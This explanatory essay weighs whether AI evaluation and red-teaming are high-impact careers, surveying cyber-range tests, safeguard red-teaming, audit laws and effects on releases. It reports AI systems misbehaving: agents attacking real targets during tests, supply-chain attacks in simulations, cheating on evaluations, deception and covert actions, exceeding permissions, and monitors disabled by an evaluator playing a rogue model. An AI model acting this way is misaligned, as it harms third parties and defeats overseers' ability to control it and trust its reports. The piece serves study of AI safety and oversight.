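# Are AI evaluation and red-teaming high-impact careers for people worried about AI risk?

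## What do evaluators and red-teamers do, and what would make the work high-impact?

AI evaluation is the systematic testing of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, and what people can make it do. Red-teaming is the part of this work in which testers deliberately attack a system or its safeguards to find failures before someone hostile does. The companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models employ people to do both, as do governments, non-profits and security firms. Many people apply for these jobs because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. Whether the jobs are a good choice for them depends on what the work involves and how one measures the good a career does.

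In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk drawing on a review of probably hundreds of assessment efforts, Bogen points out that some people use "red teaming" to mean open-ended probing of a system to see what turns up, while others mean investigating one specific attack. A law that requires "red teaming" without specifying which may get neither. Following a single test from start to finish makes it easier to see what the work involves.

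### One test from start to finish

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published the results of a test called Zero Energy. The test is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into.

Evaluators begin by naming a threat. Apollo Research, which specialises in evaluating AI deception, told the US standards agency NIST in early 2024 that evaluators who skip this step risk measuring the wrong property. AISI chose its threat because of an earlier result. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the 32-step attack in an older range, which AISI thought would take a human about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. But that network was small and weakly defended, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* acknowledges that the result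 left open whether the model could attack a well-defended one. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) sets out the new question of whether a model could find and exploit a way into a company network on its own, when the network had a reviewed security design and no deliberately planted weakness.

Someone then has to build the test. Zero Energy took five months, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI worked on it with SpecterOps, a security firm. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Most tests take less work. A typical one may be a few hundred questions with automatic scoring. Even then, the exact wording of a prompt can change the results a lot, so Apollo Research recommends averaging over several wordings.

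The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability so that a low score does not merely reflect a weak test. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, since testers learn little about whether a model could carry out an attack if it refuses to try. Results also depend on the budget. In the April tests, AISI let each run use up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving when it hit the limit. A tester with a tenth of the budget would have underestimated what the model could do.

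OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Repeated runs guard against luck, but evaluators still have to interpret the results. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating by models in every one of its cyber capability evaluations, which is one reason evaluators spend so much time reading transcripts of what a model did. They also have to look for their own mistakes. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start in the Zero Energy test and that no security team was watching the network. The test is therefore good evidence that the model can find its own route through a hardened network, but much weaker evidence about how it would do against a company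 with an active security team.

Last, the evaluators report to someone who can act on the results. In this case that was OpenAI, whose frontier safety framework (a developer's published policy tying test results to safeguards or limits) has a "Critical" level for cyber capability. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached that level. The NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences.

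The test also stopped being useful. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete. Once the best models always beat a range, it can't distinguish between the next ones, so its builders have to start again. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has had the same trouble with its measure of how long a task AI can complete. Most of the original tasks took human contractors eight hours or less, and METR (2026) explained that it needed to build more because AI was progressing rapidly. Much of an evaluator's job is therefore writing tests rather than running them.

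### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Zero Energy was a capability evaluation. The testers told the model to break in and checked whether it could. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has the choice, so the tester must make the bad behaviour possible without asking for it.

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Several AI systems had recently attacked real targets during cyber tests, though they had only been told to complete the test. One of these cases happened at AISI. According to its *Incident Report*, security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 and found that agents under evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. For GPT-6 Astra, AISI therefore used other language models to simulate the model's entire environment, so nothing it did could affect the outside world (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra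 performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The testers gave it a cyber exercise and looked for supply-chain attacks, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026).

That percentage depends on which scenarios the testers wrote, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test (known as evaluation awareness), so it doesn't predict how often the model will misbehave in ordinary use. AISI's comparison between models is more informative. GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. The test setup can also easily distort propensity results. When Apollo Research tested whether a model would deceive its users, it gave the model a scratchpad for private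 reasoning. The researchers worried that the scratchpad might be prompting the model to play a deceitful character, so they ran the experiment again without it.

Safeguard evaluations test the protections around a model, such as its trained refusals, the filters that screen its answers, and the monitors that flag suspicious users. Much red-teaming happens here, in repeated rounds of attack and repair. From May 2025, AISI's red-teamers attacked prototypes of OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how AISI probed the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI probed again, with meetings about once a week. The work produced more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to engineering fixes and to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies and trained its filters. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find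 a universal attack, and developing one set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account.

AISI had internal documents, a view of the monitor's reasoning, and an exemption from account bans, which a criminal would not have. This access made the work faster, but it also means that few outsiders could have reached some of the vulnerabilities AISI found.

Some fixes go further than others. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that it at first thought useless to an attacker. Further work produced an attack that succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that one government finding led the company to restructure its safeguards to deal with the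 whole class of weakness, rather than just patch the flaw.

A successful attack proves that a failure exists, but not how common it is in normal use. An unsuccessful attack shows only that these testers found nothing in the time they had.

### Who employs them

Developers do a great deal of testing themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, covers in-house tests of everything from health advice to evasion of monitoring, with shorter sections on outside tests by AISI and Apollo Research. METR works on the risk of losing control of AI, and its *Careers* page lists measuring what systems can do autonomously, studying whether they can evade monitoring, and publishing risk assessments. Apollo Research concentrates on deception and related behaviour. AISI tests frontier models for the British government, and its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers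 to improve model security* gives two aims, to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. CAISI, its American counterpart, is part of NIST and employs specialists in machine learning and cybersecurity. Irregular, a commercial tester, evaluates OpenAI's models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on its hard challenges rose from 17% to 39% in one model generation. University groups mostly build public benchmarks and study testing methods.

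### Counting the good a job does

What matters in judging one of these jobs is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if a person takes the job and what would have happened otherwise. Career advisers in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, have long objected that adding up everything a person achieves in a job counts too much. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the standard illustration. If a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations had chosen another career, someone else would probably have performed many of them.

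Applied to evaluation, the idea gives a rough account of value:

```
value of the work =
    (chance of finding something that matters
     × chance that someone acts on it
     × harm avoided if they do)
    + indirect benefits
    − harm done

impact of taking the job =
    value with this person in it
    − value with the replacement in it
```

This is a way to organise the argument, not a measurement, because nobody has reliable figures for most of the terms, and "harm avoided" alone can range from a hijacked web session to a catastrophe. It helps locate disagreements. For example, two people who both call evaluation overrated may hold nearly opposite views, if one thinks the tests find little and the other thinks they find plenty but companies carry on regardless.

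The top three terms are multiplied together, so if any of them is near zero, the product will be too. Even a brilliant finding prevents no harm if nobody acts on it. Bogen has seen organisations call a troubling result interesting and go ahead anyway, and recommends deciding in advance how to respond to each possible conclusion. It also matters whether the finding is new. OpenAI itself classed GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical", so how much credit AISI's testers deserve depends on what their outside confirmation changed. For example, they deserve less if the NCSC would have issued the same warning on OpenAI's word alone.

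Indirect benefits are whatever the work produces besides findings, such as better methods, software that other testers reuse, trained people and public understanding. These benefits can be large. For example, METR helped propose the frontier safety policies that most major developers have since adopted.

The harm term has two main parts, false reassurance and help to the developers. False reassurance happens when a weak test finds nothing and people conclude that there is nothing to find. As for help to the developers, OpenAI counts increased adoption of AI among the results of its work with government red-teamers. Readers will see that as a harm if they think the companies are racing towards disaster, but not if they think AI is spreading at a sensible pace.

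Taking a job can make a difference even if other people would have applied for it. The employer might not have hired anyone else at the same salary. Even if it had, the top candidate is often much better than the runner-up, who is then free to do something useful elsewhere. 80,000 Hours came to regret encouraging people to assume that an equally good candidate would replace them, and apologised to those it might have put off useful jobs. Impact can also be negative, if the replacement would have done the job better. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* gives the example of a bystander who pushes paramedics aside to resuscitate an accident victim, and saves the victim's life but damages the spine. An evaluator who beats a more careful candidate to the job and then vouches for a weak test has a similar effect.

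Even if someone would clearly do good as an evaluator or red-teamer, they might do more good in another job. They also need to estimate how much they would add in their next-best option, whether that is alignment research (making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend), policy work, or a well-paid job that lets them fund other people's work. A strong security specialist might add a lot as a red-teamer and have no alternative that comes close. Someone with a promising alignment research programme could add just as much as a red-teamer but do more good by continuing their research.

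## How is evaluation supposed to make AI safer, and why do some call it essential?

The main argument for evaluation work is that a company or government can't keep dangerous AI systems off the market while letting useful ones through unless somebody can tell them apart, which for now mostly means testing them. This argument doesn't rest on individual findings such as the Zero Energy result.

### Where the argument came from

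Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, set out an early version of the argument in a 2023 talk. Barnes asked why anyone would build an AI system that threatened humanity's survival, since hardly anybody would want to. The developers might wrongly believe it was safe, or they might know about the danger but expect a competitor to do something just as reckless if they held back. Good tests could show the first group its mistake and give the second group something definite to agree on. If every company promised to add certain protections once its models reached a certain level of ability, each would have less reason to fear that a rival would skip them. Barnes thought companies sceptical of the danger might sign too, since they wouldn't expect to reach the threshold soon. Governments could later make the same standards compulsory.

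At the time, Barnes's team was testing whether a model could copy itself to new servers, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 was far from able to do this. When the team told it to improve the program it ran in, it searched a file, got a blank result, and wrote a summary of matches it hadn't found. It also often deleted the files on its own server. Such a model plainly couldn't do anything catastrophic, so nobody needed to know whether it would refuse to. It would be hard to say the same of models that can break into a hardened company network for $168, so any argument that they are safe has to rest more on how they behave and on the protections around them.

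Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, developed the idea into a plan covering a model's whole life. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. By "extreme" they meant harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued the wrong goals. Capability evaluations therefore come first. If they show that a model could cause such harm, its developer needs strong protections against misuse and strong evidence from propensity evaluations that the model won't cause it on its own.

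Before training a model, developers would test smaller ones to try to forecast what it could do, then test the model itself at regular intervals during training. A worrying result might lead them to pause, change the training method or settle for a weaker model. Before release, they would use the results to decide whether to release the model and with what restrictions. They would then widen access gradually and keep testing, because users find new ways to use a model and companies keep updating it. The results would also determine how well a company had to guard the model against theft and what it told outsiders.

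Shevlane and colleagues called evaluation "critical governance infrastructure" and compared it with the safety testing of food, drugs, cars and airliners. But they excluded risks that depend heavily on how AI interacts with wider social, political and economic forces, since testing a model reveals little about those. The case for evaluation is therefore weaker for someone whose main worry is, say, mass unemployment than for someone worried about bioweapons or loss of control.

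### What auditors would achieve, and what has to be true

Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) makes the fullest case for evaluation. A theory of change is the chain of steps by which a piece of work is supposed to improve the world. Apollo's definition of "auditing" centres on model evaluations but also includes checks on a company's security, training plans and management.

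Evaluation directly makes AI safer by catching dangerous systems before anyone releases them, connects them to the internet, or otherwise gives them a chance to do damage. Auditors don't have to catch every flaw for this to be worthwhile, because finding some of them already reduces the risk.

Evaluation could also let alignment researchers test and improve their methods before models are deployed. Suppose a developer creates a training method to stop models deceiving people. Without a good test for deception, the developer may not learn that the method failed until a deployed model causes an accident, and even the first accident could be catastrophic. With a good test, researchers can measure deception before and after the training, discard the method if it doesn't help, and try another. Apollo Research describes this as turning alignment from a "one-shot" problem into a "many-shot" one.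 The test must be able to tell an honest model from one that has learned to pass, which is difficult. Otherwise, a method that merely taught the model to hide its deception would look like a success.

Evaluation is meant to influence governance by persuading people. A demonstration that a model can hack better than any human, or manipulate its users out of large sums of money, might convince people who would ignore a theoretical argument. Apollo hoped that such evidence would lead politicians to require safety measures, or even to slow AI development.

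In the rough account of value given earlier, the research and governance effects both count as indirect benefits. They could make evaluation worthwhile even if no company ever cancelled a release because of a test. Apollo adds some smaller effects. Audits may delay releases and so give alignment researchers more time, and a company that expects an audit may take more care. Outside auditors who work with several developers can also compare them and pass on good practice. (It also lists ways that auditing could backfire, including false confidence.)

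All this depends on eight assumptions:

1. Regulators require external, independent audits. If companies can pick their own auditors, Apollo expects a race to the bottom on cost, and so on safety.
2. Regulators require specific action after a worrying result.
3. Researchers can make progress on alignment by working with the present kind of AI system, and there is no sudden jump to systems that fool every test at once.
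4. Audits are cheap and fast enough, even if future models keep learning after release and need repeated checks.
5. Developers can contain a model during training, before anyone has audited it.
6. Only a handful of organisations can build the most powerful systems.
7. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, improves. Tests of behaviour can prove that a dangerous ability is present but not that it is absent.
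8. Developers don't train their models to pass the audits. Apollo suggests keeping some tests secret and using them rarely.

Apollo Research writes that if these turn out to be wrong, either auditors will have to change their strategy significantly or it isn't clear that auditing is "a good marginal investment of talent and time". Apollo made this concession while it was recruiting auditors.

Some of these assumptions matter more than others. Apollo sees little point in audits that never lead to safer behaviour, but thinks auditing would be harder but still possible if many organisations could build powerful AI. Some effects also depend less on the law than others. Evidence that persuades politicians is most useful before they have acted, so the lack of a legal duty to audit isn't a reason for everyone to avoid auditing. It is a much better reason to doubt the direct effect, because without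 that duty a company under commercial pressure can ignore the auditor. It is also unwise to take the fifth assumption, about containment, for granted, because agents under test at AISI have already acted against real people and organisations.

### How a safety framework uses a test

Companies put the idea into practice through frontier safety frameworks. The details vary, but the basic rule has three parts:

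```
threshold:  if the model can do X
test:       and an evaluation shows that it can (or can't rule it out)
safeguard:  then protection Y must be in place before the developer
            goes on to train, use or release the model
```

A capability threshold might be the ability to attack well-defended computer networks without human help, and the safeguards required at that threshold might be filters, monitors and tighter protection against theft of the model. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber capability is one such threshold.

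If a safety rule uses a vague phrase like "could help with a cyberattack," someone has to turn it into tasks that a model either completes or doesn't. Otherwise, nobody knows when the rule applies. Red-teamers then have to attack the model's safeguards to find out whether they work. After release, a new tool or a relaxed filter can make the earlier results out of date, so testers have to test the model again.

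The timing of tests also matters, because a company that tests only at the end of training may find that its staff have been using a dangerous model for weeks. Barnes's team tried to get some warning by correcting a model's mistakes by hand. If the model could finish the task after a few corrections, it was close to the threshold. If it immediately failed in five new ways, it was still some distance away.

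Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) agree with Bogen that the response to results should be decided in advance. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, they recommend that AI companies commit before an audit to specific actions for specific results, preferably on a numerical scale.

Evaluation is essential for rules of the form "stop if the model can do X", which are useless without a way to find out whether it can. But not every rule has that form. California's main AI safety law decides which models count as "frontier" by the amount of computing used to train them, which can be checked without a capability evaluation. A government that banned all training above a certain size would mostly need people to keep track of chips and data centres. Conditional rules suit people who want AI development to continue until there are signs of danger. Those who think it should stop now have less use for threshold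 tests, though they may still value the results as evidence to show politicians.

### What the law requires

Apollo's first two assumptions were about regulation, which barely existed for frontier AI in 2023. There is much more now, but most of it requires companies to describe their own testing rather than accept testing by outsiders.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it:

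- sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assesses whether its models have reached them
- applies safeguards based on the results
- reviews the results and the safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards.

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. It must also regularly send the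 state summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses, but not these summaries.

SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds and tests, and doesn't require anyone to hire an outside evaluator. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), describes a duty to disclose the involvement of third-party evaluators "(if any)", so a company that used none could report that. But a developer must comply with its own framework and must not make materially misleading statements about doing so. A company that publishes a promise to run a test therefore has a legal duty to run it.

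New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the amended version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the duties to publish a framework and summarise assessments are nearly identical to California's. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 also required an annual audit by an independent third party and banned companies from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments of March 2026 removed both provisions. The ban would have come closer than anything in SB 53 to Apollo's second assumption, that a bad result should have legal consequences.

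Illinois has since brought the audit back. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed by Governor JB Pritzker on 6 July 2026, requires developers to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. No other US state had done this for frontier AI. But the auditors check whether a company has followed its own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). An auditor might confirm that a developer ran every cyber test it promised without asking whether those tests were any good. And since the developer retains the auditor, the law hasn't removed the incentive problem that worried Apollo.

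California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September. One sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The other requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and, from that date, bars unregistered people from carrying out audits covered by the law. OpenAI supported both. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. Neither law adds a requirement for frontier developers to be audited.

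The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. A voluntary Code of Practice for the Act sets out how to comply and includes a role for independent outside evaluators. The code also covers more kinds of harm than the California and New York laws do. Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts California's public reports with the EU's system, in which companies report directly to regulators.

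The American part of this demand could shrink. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, and Cooley notes that this could affect both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Illinois has tried to protect its audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that companies may follow an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's only if it requires third-party audits that are at least as rigorous. A federal law that overrode the Illinois Act altogether would remove that condition.

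### From testing models to auditing companies

Some supporters of evaluation think that even thorough model testing gives outsiders too little information about the company behind the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) for auditors who can see confidential information and check a developer's safety and security claims themselves. A company's own testers know its systems best, but they may share their colleagues' blind spots, and managers may press them to approve a release on time.

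The paper warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor correctly assesses what they examined but reaches the wrong conclusion about the company. They might test a well-behaved public chatbot while staff use a more dangerous internal model. They might test the right model but miss a later change to its filters or tools. Safeguards that work in a single conversation may fail once the model is part of an agent that takes hundreds of steps. Even if the public service is secure, a thief may be able to copy the model from a poorly protected research server and run it without safeguards.

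Outside testing in late 2025 was a long way from dealing with these problems. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had only the access that an ordinary user has. The typical assessment was a one-off snapshot of a model's capabilities, done under a confidential contract. To make the differences between audits visible, they proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What auditors do | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
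|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Test one system for a few weeks, with some internal information | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Spend months on systems and company practices, interview staff, repeat some internal tests | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Monitor the company for years, with full access to its models and the right to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
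| AAL-4 | Verify continuously on the assumption that the company is trying to cheat, with inspections of hardware | Entirely new ways to cheat; tampered hardware supplies | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had reached, and they count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, though they thought heavy investment might make both possible during 2027. AAL-4 is meant for cases like an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

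The paper describes its cost figures as very uncertain, but they suggest that money need not be the main obstacle to meeting Apollo's fourth assumption. Barnes argued in 2023 that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run could reasonably spend a few percent of that on checking whether the result was dangerous. A $1 million audit would be 1% of a $100 million run. Delay, confidentiality and a shortage of qualified people may be harder to deal with. Some of the paper's many contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would gain from more auditing. That doesn't make them wrong, and they are frank about the weakness of existing assessments, including their own field's best work.

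Supporters disagree about who should employ the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want mostly private organisations under public oversight, because governments struggle to recruit specialists and keep up with the technology. Stein and colleagues looked at nine auditing regimes in high-risk fields, including aviation, and found that public bodies were more involved where the potential harm was great, the information sensitive and the facts expensive to verify. They conclude that governments should take a direct part in the most safety-critical model tests and leave much of the security and governance auditing to private firms. The case studies show how other industries divide the work but don't measure which division is safest, so the evidence for this conclusion is only suggestive. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU might need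 hundreds of public employees for this work.

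## Have evaluations changed what companies and governments do?

Evaluations have led AI companies to fix many weaknesses in their safeguards, and they have helped persuade governments that advanced AI can be dangerous. Evaluations have seldom kept a model off the market. It is often hard to tell how much credit evaluators deserve, because a company that fixes a problem after a test may already have known about it, and a government that cites a finding may have had other reasons to act.

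### Releases

One outside evaluation may have blocked or delayed a model, though a critic claimed in early 2026 that none ever had. In May 2025, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo Research had tested an early version of the model, found that it readily deceived people, and advised against deploying it, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic released a later version. But its own staff had seen similar behaviour in early versions and blamed it largely on a flaw they later fixed, so they would probably have held back the version Apollo tested anyway.

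A stronger counterexample came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic distributing two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to anyone outside the United States or to foreign nationals inside it. According to Fortune (2026), the restriction covered Anthropic's non-citizen employees, and the company said it had no choice but to disable the models for everyone.

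The order followed red-teaming of Fable 5. Anthropic had said it had constrained the new models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, but Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 found a workaround that gave them the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. The head of a cybersecurity company, who had seen the research, said it wasn't meant for offensive use. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare.

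So the claim about blocked models is out of date. Testers outside Anthropic found that a safeguard on one model failed, and two models then went offline for nearly three weeks. But the testers were companies trying out a new release, which is quite different from the independent audits that Apollo Research and others had in mind.

It is also unclear how much the finding mattered to the officials who acted on it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the government hasn't published its order. The government had also been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, treats that fight as a reason to distrust the government's motives, but accepts that the export controls may have been legitimate.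 The government probably wouldn't have issued the order without the workaround, since that was the security problem officials cited, but the workaround alone may not have been enough. Officials on better terms with the company might have asked it to patch the flaw and left the models online.

The government then slowed an OpenAI release. On 26 June, the company released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. It said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and that officials had asked for a limited start. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

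Testing played a less obvious part in this delay. METR had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, but OpenAI said it limited the launch because the government asked it to, and didn't mention any worrying test result. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, complained that officials had not hired the experts they needed, which left an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models. The Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI complied partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. If that's right, the flaw in Fable 5 helped delay GPT-5.6 too, regardless of GPT-5.6's own test results.

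Routine testing before a release has had less visible effect. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission, but OpenAI still released the model. OpenAI described it as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, although AISI's comparison with earlier models had suggested the opposite. Both could be right, since they used different scenarios. But a company has little reason to delay a release to investigate bad results from outsiders when its own tests look good.

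The Zero Energy test had a similarly limited effect on the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week. OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cyber capability at launch, about two weeks before AISI published its results. The published report therefore can't have caused the rating, although OpenAI may already have seen the results privately. OpenAI also had other evidence that its models were improving quickly. In Irregular's tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra solved 30% of medium-difficulty challenges, compared with 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although neither solved any in the hardest category.

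AISI's confirmation would have been more valuable if OpenAI had rated the model below the threshold. A company has little to gain from exaggerating how dangerous its product is, so OpenAI's "Critical" rating was fairly believable even without AISI's confirmation. A low rating would have let OpenAI avoid expensive safeguards, so outsiders would have had more reason to check it.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote before changing its name in 2025, describes the science as too new for tests to certify a system as safe. AISI hoped instead to check companies' claims, inform the government and help developers. It never set out to decide which systems could be released, so counting blocked releases misses most of what it was trying to do.

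### Fixes

Evaluators have had more success getting companies to fix specific problems. OpenAI made changes while AISI was repeatedly attacking its biological safeguards, and the attacks almost certainly prompted those changes, although OpenAI might have found some of the same vulnerabilities later on its own.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, shows that some safeguards have become harder to defeat. AISI's red-teamers looked for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse, meaning attacks that work across a wide range of harmful requests. Finding one took about 10 minutes in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later, roughly 40 times as long. But the red-teamers still found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

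A fortyfold increase matters a lot against an amateur who will give up after an hour, but much less against a determined team, for whom seven hours is one day's work. The comparison also can't show how much of the improvement came from AISI's feedback, because developers had other reasons to strengthen their safeguards, including red-teaming by their own staff.

OpenAI runs automated red-teaming to find attacks, uses what it learns to improve the next model, and then checks that the old attacks no longer work. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are OpenAI's own tests, and a new kind of attack might succeed much more often. Even so, a red-teamer's discovery can lead directly to a safer product this way, without a regulator's involvement.

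Evaluators have also helped train models to behave better. OpenAI and Apollo Research tested models for "covert actions", which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. They treated these as a sign of scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how they then trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions.

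The researchers wrote a short set of principles, starting with a ban on covert actions and strategic deception, and trained the models to reason about them before acting. They then ran 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built these tests separately from the training material, so that a model couldn't pass just by memorizing that material. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

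This is close to the "many-shot" alignment work that Apollo Research had hoped for, but it is hard to tell whether the models had become more honest or had just learned to pass the tests. They had become more likely to recognise that they were being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed that thought from a model's reasoning and decreased when they added it. Some of the roughly thirtyfold improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

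OpenAI also tested the trained models on conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, including cases where a model might claim to have finished work it hadn't done. Deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that it measured this differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, and it doesn't fully understand why the improvement was smaller. Still, a cut of about half seems a safer guide than 97% to how much the training would help real users.

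Apollo Research built training environments for this study as well as leading the evaluations and analysis, while OpenAI led most of the model training. OpenAI renewed the partnership afterwards and said it was expanding its own team. But in April 2025, five months before the study came out, OpenAI had already added two related topics to its safety framework: sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, and undermining safeguards. OpenAI was clearly already interested in the problem, so the study's main contribution was a promising method and a better understanding of the method's limits.

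### Public understanding

AI companies use their newest models internally before most outsiders know they exist. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study this internal use. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how staff used and monitored them.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examines whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly did, but only for a small one. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents couldn't have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or kept one going if the company made a serious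 effort to shut it down.

In assessing agents' means, METR found that they could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. To judge motive, METR gave little weight to artificial propensity tests and relied heavily on real incidents, some of which companies had reported to it privately. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case where an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

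The best evidence on opportunity came from David Rein of METR, who worked as an embedded evaluator, an outsider working inside the developer. Rein spent weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* also mentions overly broad permissions and cloud jobs that nobody was monitoring. But the monitors can read a model's reasoning, and they would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had been reading Rein's notes in the same way. METR therefore thought the monitors would be very hard for the models of the time to beat.

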